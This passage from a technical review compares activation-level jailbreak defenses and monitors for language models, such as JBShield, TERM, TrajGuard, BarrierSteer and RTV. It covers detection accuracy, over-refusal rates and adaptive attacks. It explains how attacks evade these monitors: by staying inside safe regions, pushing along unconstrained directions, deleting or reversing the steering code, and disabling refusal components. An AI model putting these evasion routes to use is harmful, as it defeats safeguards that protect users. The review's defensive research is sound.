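Overlap in a PCA plot is much weaker evidence. The plot shows the axes along which the prompts vary most, and these may reflect length or subject instead of harm, as Jailbreak Antidote's direction may. Two groups can then look mixed even if another axis separates them almost perfectly.

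Gao and colleagues made their largest plots with multidimensional scaling, which can't fully preserve the distances between points. For example, 4,097 points can all be the same distance from one another in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but at most three can in a plane. A gap or an overlap in the plots therefore needs checking in the full space.

That check can also mislead. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can separate almost any 4,097 points into two groups, however they are labeled, so a hundred harmful and a hundred harmless states would be perfectly separable even with random labels. The fair test is to fit the surface to some prompts and measure its accuracy on others. JBShield does well on such a test with only two directions, at least for familiar attacks, so the overlap in Gao and colleagues' plots doesn't rule out simple boundaries.

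Even with an accurate map of the states, a defender wouldn't know which of them lead to harmful answers. ABD moved every AutoDAN state into the ball around the harmful prompts, but most of those attacks still worked.

### Harmful features that survive an attack

A jailbroken state can also look harmless in one respect and harmful in another. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. They worked backwards from a direction linked to refusal in a middle layer to find how much each head contributes to it. Then they compared the heads' activity on harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those harmful prompts.

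In Llama-3-8B, 21 attention heads responded to plain harmful requests but much less to the jailbreak versions, and most of these were in the first four layers. Another 17 heads, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Most of this difference was caused by the text that the attacker adds, which suppressed the early heads and activated the middle ones. Both kinds responded similarly to the words of the harmful request.

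Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the 21 early heads while Llama-3-8B processed plain harmful requests, and the share of harmful answers rose from about 0% to 95.0%. Suppressing all 21 gave 99.5%, compared with 4.0% for 21 random heads. A jailbreak could prevent refusal by suppressing these heads, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

It's less clear how much of the harm signal survives. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the average strength of refusal-related activity was 0.0086 for plain harmful requests and 0.0062 for successful jailbreaks, so 72% remained. In Llama-2-7B, 56% remained (0.222 out of 0.397). When Yin and colleagues suppressed the heads that respond to jailbreaks, activity fell by only another 14% and 18%, so other components must sustain most of it. The comparison also leaves out harmless prompts, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining activity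 is a response to harm.

Yin and colleagues needed pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. About 10,000 attack samples produced only 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B, so Gao and colleagues' objection to small samples applies here too. Small samples are a general problem for this kind of research, because models that resist jailbreaks better yield fewer successful ones to learn from.

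The surviving signal is useful for detection. Yin and colleagues built a detector from the components that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, its average F1 score over ten datasets was 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text. On Llama-2-7B, it scored only 0.752. These results support JBShield's assumption that the model often still represents the prompt as harmful during an attack. They also suggest reading several layers, since a detector limited to the suppressed early heads would miss the signal.

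### TERM: correcting without a target

TERM monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while writing an answer, without using a safe region or safety direction. If the spread stays unusually high, TERM weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the hidden state.

For each token, an attention head gives weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. TERM measures their spread with normalized entropy:

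$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

This is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if all tokens get equal weight. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.68.

TERM averages this value over the heads of one layer and over recent tokens. The average at the end of the prompt serves as a baseline, because some harmless prompts naturally produce widely spread attention. During the answer, TERM subtracts the baseline and a small margin, divides the result by its typical recent size, and converts it into a number $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. It then updates a running score:

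$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t$$

With $\rho$ close to 1, a brief jump in $\eta_t$ hardly matters, but a sustained rise pushes the score up. The score controls the correction. If the layer receives the state $h_{\text{in}}$ and would normally pass on $h_{\text{out}}$, TERM passes on

$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(1 - \beta C_t,\ -1)$$

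With $\beta = 4$, a score of 0 leaves the layer's contribution unchanged, a score of 0.25 removes it, and a score of 0.5 reverses it.

The researchers tested TERM on seven attacks and measured over-refusal on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. The table includes their rerun of Jailbreak Antidote and the strongest competing method, AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of fixed steering directions for each prompt. Each cell gives the defense success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

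| Model | No defense | Jailbreak Antidote | AdaSteer | TERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% / 5.6% | 76.6% / 8.6% | 91.9% / 2.1% | 97.0% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% / 5.0% | 69.6% / 6.8% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 98.4% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% / 13.7% | 41.6% / 16.7% | 85.9% / 7.2% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

TERM stops the most attacks on all three models and also reduces over-refusal. Jailbreak Antidote's score on Llama-3.1-8B is close to the 78.0% that Shen and colleagues reported, but its score on Gemma-2-9B is far below their 78.1%. The gap could arise because the two tests used different attacks, or because Jailbreak Antidote's strength has to be tuned for each model.

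TERM's gains are much less consistent on other models. On the three models in the table, the defense success rate rises by 57 to 59 percentage points. On nine others, the median gain is about 6 points. Some of these, such as Llama-3.2-3B, already blocked about 95% of attacks and had little room to improve. But Qwen3-8B blocked only 66.7% without a defense, and TERM raised this to 68.4%. On Qwen3-14B, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

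It's also unclear why the correction makes the model refuse rather than write nonsense. The researchers describe it as damping, but when they allowed it to shrink the layer's contribution without reversing it, the defense success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 41.7%, barely above the 38.1% for no defense. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from reversing what the layer adds.

The running score seems to protect harmless prompts. Without accumulation over time, over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 83.4%, and without the prompt's own baseline it rose to 77.8%, while the defense still blocked about 94% of attacks. So TERM needs an estimate of normal behavior, but it takes much of it from the current prompt instead of a collection of examples.

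The choice of layer still depends on outside examples. The researchers chose it by measuring how well attention entropy separates harmful requests from GSM8K math problems, and found nearly perfect separation in some layers. But the two sets also differ in subject and style, so this is weak evidence that entropy tracks harm.

### TrajGuard: monitoring the answer

Part of the dispute over where jailbroken states lie may come from looking only at the end of the prompt. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) followed the hidden state through the answer. Jailbroken states often overlapped with harmless ones at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the states of harmful instructions as the model wrote its answer. The drift began almost at once in Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

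TrajGuard estimates its regions from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At each of eight layers, it fits a normal distribution to each group, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the states spread around it. The distance from a state $h$ to a group is

$$d(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

This squared Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the group's usual spread in that direction. The risk score is the distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful one:

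$$r(h) = d_{\text{harmless}}(h) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h)$$

In one dimension, suppose the harmless states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful states have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A state at 1 scores $1^2/1 - 3^2/4 = -1.25$, so it looks harmless, while a state at 3 scores $3^2/1 - 1^2/4 = 8.75$, so it looks harmful.

If the two groups have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the boundary is flat. Otherwise it is curved, as in BarrierSteer, but a formula gives its shape, so no network has to be trained. The method requires the states to be roughly normally distributed. The covariance is also hard to estimate, because in 4,096 dimensions the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. Liu and colleagues add a constant to the matrix's diagonal, which keeps small estimation errors from dominating the distance.

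A single token's score is noisy, so TrajGuard averages over the last eight tokens and all eight layers, then smooths the result over time. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge checks the prompt and the unfinished answer. By default the judge is the model itself, with a separate instruction to check for harm. If the judge classifies the answer as unsafe, generation stops. If not, TrajGuard resets the risk score and the model continues, without TrajGuard ever correcting the hidden state.

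Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table shows average attack success rates and includes, for comparison, Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that checked only the prompts.

| Model | No defense | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

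TrajGuard is usually slightly better than Qwen3Guard, though on Mistral-7B it's slightly worse. It adds much less delay, at 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna-7B compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. It typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but needed about 86 on average to stop DeepInception attacks. By then, a service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown the user the beginning of the answer.

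The default judge seems to have missed some attacks that the monitor caught. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception succeeded 16% of the time with the default judge, but never when the judge was a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks. The new judge can stop only answers that the monitor flags, so the monitor must have flagged the earlier successes too.

### False alarms

The judge matters even more for harmless prompts. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on Vicuna-7B by 18.4 percentage points, while the full system raised it by 1.0. The false positive rate below 1.5% that Liu and colleagues give in their abstract is also an increase over the undefended model. Undefended Vicuna-7B had a false positive rate of 37.0% on XSTest, and TrajGuard added 1.5 points.

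Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false positive rate is modest. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of harmless conversations. It catches 95 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms are wrong. If the defense corrects the model's activations after every alarm, each false alarm alters a harmless answer.

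A defender can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the right threshold depends on the harmless text used to set it. SALLIE is a severe example of this problem. It compares a prompt's state with about 65,000 stored examples, finds the nearest few at each layer, and averages the malicious share across layers. A region built this way can have almost any shape, unlike a box or a polytope.

Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless prompts in a validation set. On new harmless text, it flagged 0.5% with Phi-3.5 and 6% with Gemma-3, 60 times the limit. They gave several other detectors the same limit, and the results on new text were often worse. EEG-Defender flagged 77% of harmless texts, and PIShield, a detector of malicious instructions, flagged all of them.

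The validation set was large enough but not varied enough. Of its 14,292 harmless texts, 14,042 were exam questions from MMLU. The harmless test texts came from three other sources. Two of them, a set of yes-or-no questions and a set of general instructions, caused most of the false alarms with Gemma-3. The English floor for activation capping fails in other languages for a similar reason.

Adding varied harmless examples is still a sensible remedy, but the results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* aren't evidence for it. Mitra (2026) reported that probes (small classifiers that read hidden states) trained on narrow data flagged 80% to 100% of unfamiliar harmless prompts, and that adding 150 varied harmless examples cut this to between 0% and 1%. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results are not supported.

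A low false positive rate wouldn't make a region good for corrections either, since Safety Polytope gave better corrections than a more accurate classifier.

### Probes outside the laboratory

AI companies have started to build hidden-state probes for use with real customers. Mitra's review of earlier work, which the faulty code doesn't affect, mentions a report that such a probe was deployed on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that their company, Reflection AI, built for its model Beam-501B-A23B. They integrated it into two widely used programs for running language models, but customers' conversations may not pass through it yet.

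With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions in validation, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a second language model reading the text. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and running it on an extra GPU reduced output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. These results suggest reading hidden states is practical on a model much larger than those in the jailbreak studies. But the probe is designed to detect cyber misuse, so it may be less accurate on other kinds of harm.

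Alfano and colleagues' training labels are more precise than BarrierSteer's, which apply to whole answers. A language model divided each session into passages and labeled them separately, so a refusal can count as safe even if it follows a harmful request. Passages with uncertain labels don't count directly in training. Within a harmful passage, training concentrates on the tokens that already score highest. If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, a typical weighting gives the third about 95% of the weight, so training does little to push the probe toward scoring innocuous words as harmful.

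Both accounts concern detection, which is easier to add to a service than correction because a detector can leave the model's output unchanged until it raises an alarm. Alfano and colleagues suggest that an alert could trigger steering towards a safe response, but they measured how well the probe detects misuse, not how well the steering works.

Projecting hidden states onto a fixed safe region would also not be enough to turn their probe into a correction, because the probe keeps a memory of the session. The same hidden state can be acceptable in one conversation and trigger an alarm in another, so the nearest acceptable state would depend on everything that came before.

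## Whether attacks get around the boundary

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that researchers prepared against the undefended model. A defender learns a little from attack types that went into building the defense, more from types that didn't, and most from an adaptive attack on the defended model. The six defenses have faced quite different tests:

| Defense | Attack types used to build or tune it | Other prepared types tested | Adaptive test |
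| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Boundary Defense | One (GCG-Universal) | AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception and others | None known |
| Jailbreak Antidote | None | All ten | None known |
| JBShield | Each type it defends against | A few, by swapping calibration sets | By its authors and by outsiders |
| Safety Polytope | The three most effective | Five | By its authors and by a rival group |
| BarrierSteer | All nine | None | By its authors |
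| Activation capping | Persona prompts, to choose settings | None | None known |

Attack types that a defense wasn't trained on can still be an easy test. On Ministral-8B, the three attack types that Safety Polytope (SaP) apparently trained on succeeded 1.5% of the time on average, and the five other prepared types succeeded 1.7% of the time. But three of those five use the model's gradients to find their text, as GCG does, so they were hardly new. Jailbreak Antidote's results are a better guide to how a defense handles new attacks, because Shen and colleagues computed its direction without any attack prompts.

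### Adaptive attacks on SaP and BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on both defenses. With SaP it succeeded 63% to 76% of the time on four models, close to the rates without a defense. BarrierSteer did much better on three of the models:

| Model | Adaptive ASR, headline result | Adaptive ASR at $\alpha = 0.01$ | Range over seven strengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.6% | 18.7% | 1.6% to 18.7% |
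| Ministral-8B | 19.6% | 61.3% | 3.3% to 74.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.8% | 24.8% | 1.3% to 56.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.0% | 73.0% | 53.0% to 73.0% |

The Gemma figure has a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs, so the attack might succeed 30% of the time against one barrier and 76% against another. A shortage of unsafe training data doesn't explain Gemma's poor result, because its barriers were trained on about 669,000 unsafe token states and Llama-2's on only 100,000.

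The second column matters because, as with the prepared attacks, three of the headline figures match the results for a strength of 0.1, not the 0.01 given in the paper's main text. For Llama-2 and Gemma, 0.1 also gives the lowest adaptive success rate, so the headline figures may be too favorable to the defense.

The attacker optimized against the model while BarrierSteer was correcting the model's hidden states. Tran and colleagues don't say whether the attacker could also read those states, the barriers or their gradients. They leave for future work stronger attacks that directly account for how the correction responds. The full attack took only 30 to 40 minutes for each model and training run, so an attacker could search for much longer. They also tested their own defense, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test.

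These later figures for SaP conflict with the original ones. Chen and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 14% on Ministral-8B and 100% on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 60%, 100% and 100% without a defense. They may have used prompts tailored to the undefended model, because they don't describe rerunning the attack's search with SaP on, and their figures are identical across five training runs, which would be odd if they had searched afresh each time. The two groups also used different correction settings. The later figures are probably the better guide for an attacker who knows about SaP, although they come from a group that proposed a competing method.

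### The price of a stronger correction

A defender can raise $\alpha$, which makes BarrierSteer pull states back faster. On Qwen2-1.5B this stops most adaptive attacks, but the model also refuses far more harmless prompts and loses general knowledge:

| $\alpha$ | Prepared attacks, ASR | Adaptive attack, ASR | XSTest refusals | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
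| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 4.7% | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 9.3% | 74.1% | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halves the success rate of adaptive attacks, while refusals of harmless prompts rise by only about one point and MMLU accuracy stays the same. The next increase halves the success rate again but doubles refusals of harmless prompts. At higher strengths, the model refuses most harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the low success rates are weak evidence that BarrierSteer can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

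Prepared attacks almost never succeed at any strength in the table, so a defender who tested only against them would have no reason to prefer 0.01 to 0.001.

Another version of BarrierSteer avoids some of the damage by correcting only for the two barriers that the state violates most. At $\alpha = 1$, the adaptive attack succeeded 3.2% of the time and MMLU accuracy was 54.3%, but the model still refused 74.3% of the XSTest prompts. A strong correction can therefore preserve the model's knowledge, but neither version avoids the extra refusals.

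The tradeoff is sharper for Ministral-8B. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6% to 11.3%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 68% and accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 62.6% to 10.3%.

On Gemma-2-9B, extra strength buys nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 53% of the time at all seven strengths, and the highest strength cost more than six points of MMLU accuracy. Changing how sharply BarrierSteer merges its barriers didn't help either. (These figures are noisy. Tran and colleagues report 64% in one experiment and 54% in another for what appear to be identical settings.)

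### An outside test of JBShield

In JBShield's own evaluation, adaptive attacks based on GCG never succeeded against Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the defense again with a new attack, in which the attacker could see the model's weights, hidden states and gradients, as well as JBShield's directions and thresholds. In the strongest of five main settings, the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full defense with its correction.

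These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. The search found one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack worked on about 47 of the 100 against the detector and 27 against the full defense. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind still left the attack with a success rate of 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector.

The gap between 0% and 47% shows how much can depend on who designs the attack. Derya and Sunar say that the original paper doesn't describe its adaptive attack in detail and that they found no public code for it, so they couldn't check why it failed. The same caution applies to BarrierSteer's results and to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement detector, because each defense has been attacked only by its own authors.

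### How a boundary can fail

An attack can succeed in at least four ways. The model's activation state may never leave the estimated safe region. It may move in a direction that no constraint covers. Later layers or tokens may undo the correction. The corrected state may also be inside the region but not lead to a refusal. The evidence for these four is uneven, and most papers report only whether the attack worked.

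There is good evidence that some states never leave the region. The attack on JBShield produced prompts that almost always stayed out of the toxic cone, which is enough to avoid being flagged. Chen and colleagues also tested SaP's facets as a plain detector, which made the next word "Sorry" whenever a state crossed a facet, without changing the state. On Qwen2-1.5B, the adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time, so most of these attacks probably never crossed a facet, although the model may sometimes have carried on after the apology. Since harmless and jailbroken states overlap in many of the published plots, a defender can't always fix this by drawing a tighter boundary.

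On Ministral-8B, the detector version stopped every adaptive attack, while the correction let through 14%, so the facets caught those attacks but the correction failed to stop them. The facets also caught a lot of harmless text. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5% with the detector, but only to 63.3% with the correction. SaP must therefore be correcting states on many ordinary exam questions without changing the answers, and a correction that mild may also leave some harmful answers unchanged.

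The most likely problem for SaP and activation capping is an attack that moves activations in a direction no constraint covers, since their safe regions are open in almost every direction. For example, capping's floor treats the angel and demon personas alike. Derya and Sunar measured the problem more directly for JBShield. They compared hidden states with the refusal direction, which runs between the average harmless and the average harmful state, at several layers and token positions. Successful attack prompts produced a profile that neither harmless nor plain harmful prompts normally have, and JBShield had no rule that excluded it.

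The idea that later layers undo corrections during jailbreaks is mostly conjecture. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied why models keep writing coherent text after their hidden states are disturbed. They observed basins in representation space and found that steering works by moving a state from one basin to another. The model was more likely to switch to the intended language when they adjusted the strength of the push so that it carried the state into another basin. Their test concerned languages rather than refusals, but if safety works the same way, a correction that stops short of the next basin might fade in later layers.

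Later layers can also counteract an attack. Derya and Sunar found that the attack prompts looked ambiguous at layer 18 of Llama-3-8B, but the layers after that had moved them closer to the harmful prompts by layer 32.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also recover from steering partway through an answer, sometimes correcting themselves while constant steering is still applied to every token. This happens at intermediate strengths, since weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the text incoherent. In that study, steering made the answers worse, so recovery was desirable. Nobody has shown that a jailbroken model recovers from a safety correction in the same way. To check, researchers could record the corrected state and follow it through the later layers and tokens in attacks that succeed.

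ABD's failure against AutoDAN is still the clearest evidence that a state can be inside a region without leading to a refusal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* helps explain how this can happen in models that read both images and text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared openly harmful requests that the models refused with ones they answered when an image was attached. Using hidden states from middle and deep layers, simple classifiers could distinguish refused, jailbroken and harmless prompts almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. The models seem to have recognized the harm and answered anyway, so a correction that only restores recognition wouldn't be enough.

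Gemma-2-9B's poor result with BarrierSteer could occur because the barriers never fire during the attack, or because the corrected states still lead to harmful answers. Raising $\alpha$ wouldn't help in either case. Counting how often the barriers fire in successful attacks would show which explanation is right, but Tran and colleagues don't report this count.

### Do the free dimensions matter?

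Constraining one direction leaves thousands of others free, but an attacker can use that freedom only if some free direction leads to harmful answers and some prompt can move the hidden state that way, since the attacker can't set the state directly. The number of free directions therefore doesn't prove the common claim that an attacker can always go around these defenses.

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request whenever the state's component $x$ along the safety direction is at least 2, and the defense keeps $x$ at 3 or more. Then the model refuses every harmful request, even if the other 4,095 dimensions are free. Now suppose the model refuses only when $x + y \ge 3$, where $y$ is the component along another direction. A state with $x = 3$ and $y = -2$ satisfies the defense, but the model answers the request. An attack can therefore defeat the defense using one free direction, if that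 direction affects refusal and a prompt can move the state far enough along it.

Wei and colleagues provide the best counterexample to the argument. Their defense finds the direction $d$ (of length 1) from the average refused state to the average jailbroken one. It then removes whatever the image adds along that direction:

$$h' = h - \langle h - h_{\text{text}},\ d\rangle\, d$$

Here $h_{\text{text}}$ is the state for the same prompt without the image. The corrected state has the same component along $d$ as the text-only prompt, but the image can still move it in every other direction. Those other directions gave attackers almost no help: an attacker who knew everything about the defense succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 12% for one who knew nothing about it. However, the defenders ran this test themselves, and the correction does nothing against jailbreaks that work through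 the text alone.

A defense that constrains few dimensions can also be hard to evade. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses only 15 numbers, which measure similarity to the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. RTV flags a prompt if its profile is far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of both harmless and plain harmful prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. The best adaptive attack on RTV succeeded only 7% of the time. Derya and Sunar contrast this with earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, whose attacks evaded detectors that use thousands of dimensions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those attackers had more direct access to the model's inputs.

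Derya and Sunar think RTV is hard to evade because suppressing refusal conflicts with looking harmless. I doubt this because models don't normally refuse harmless prompts, so the two aims should mostly be compatible. A more likely reason is that an attacker has to match the whole profile across several layers at once, and later layers change the state in ways that are hard to control through a prompt.

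### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a boundary doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. On Llama-2-7B, BarrierSteer cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 72% to 1.6%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 63 attempts to succeed once, up from 1.4, and each failure would give the company running the model another chance to notice the attack. On Gemma-2-9B, where the attack succeeds 53% of the time, the attacker would need about two attempts.

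Derya and Sunar measured an average of 514.5 search steps per request for attacks on RTV, 13 times the 39.6 for JBShield. This probably understates the difference. The JBShield average can't include the 12 requests for which the search failed, because at the limit of 600 steps each, they alone would have used 7,200 steps, too many for an average of 39.6. With failed searches included, each success against JBShield took about 230 steps and each success against RTV about 7,350, roughly 32 times as many.

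Making one kind of attack require 32 times the resources doesn't help much if an attacker can switch to another that the defense often misses. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield detected 77% and 97%. PAIR prompts are fluent, and their hidden states look much like those of harmless prompts. Some of the prompts RTV missed would have failed anyway, so its miss rates aren't attack success rates.

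A boundary may still be worth using alongside other defenses. Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer as an extra layer rather than a worst-case guarantee.

### Removing or reversing the correction

The correction is extra code, and anyone who runs the model can delete it to restore the original. These defenses therefore can't stop a user who runs a private copy of a downloadable model.

The same code can make a model less safe, as Jailbreak Antidote does when its strength is negative. Tran and colleagues warn that someone could train barriers on the wrong examples and steer a model towards unsafe answers.

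A developer can cause similar harm by accident. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes steering meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. It worked, but it also made the model easier to jailbreak, even for attackers who couldn't see or change the steering. A company that runs a safety correction alongside other steering should therefore test the two together.

Building the defense into the weights makes it harder to undo but doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026), someone with access to a model's internals can find and disable the parts that produce refusals, and defenses that depend on a fixed set of parts then fail. The paper proposes training backup routes to refusal that take over when the main one fails. This should help against limited damage, though an attacker who controls the weights could presumably target the backups too.

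The defenses make more sense for a company that runs the model on its own computers. Its users can't change the correction, and they usually can't see the hidden states or gradients that Derya and Sunar gave their attacker. Attacking such a service should be harder than in the adaptive tests, unless the model's weights are public, because an attacker can then search for a prompt on a private copy and use it on the service.
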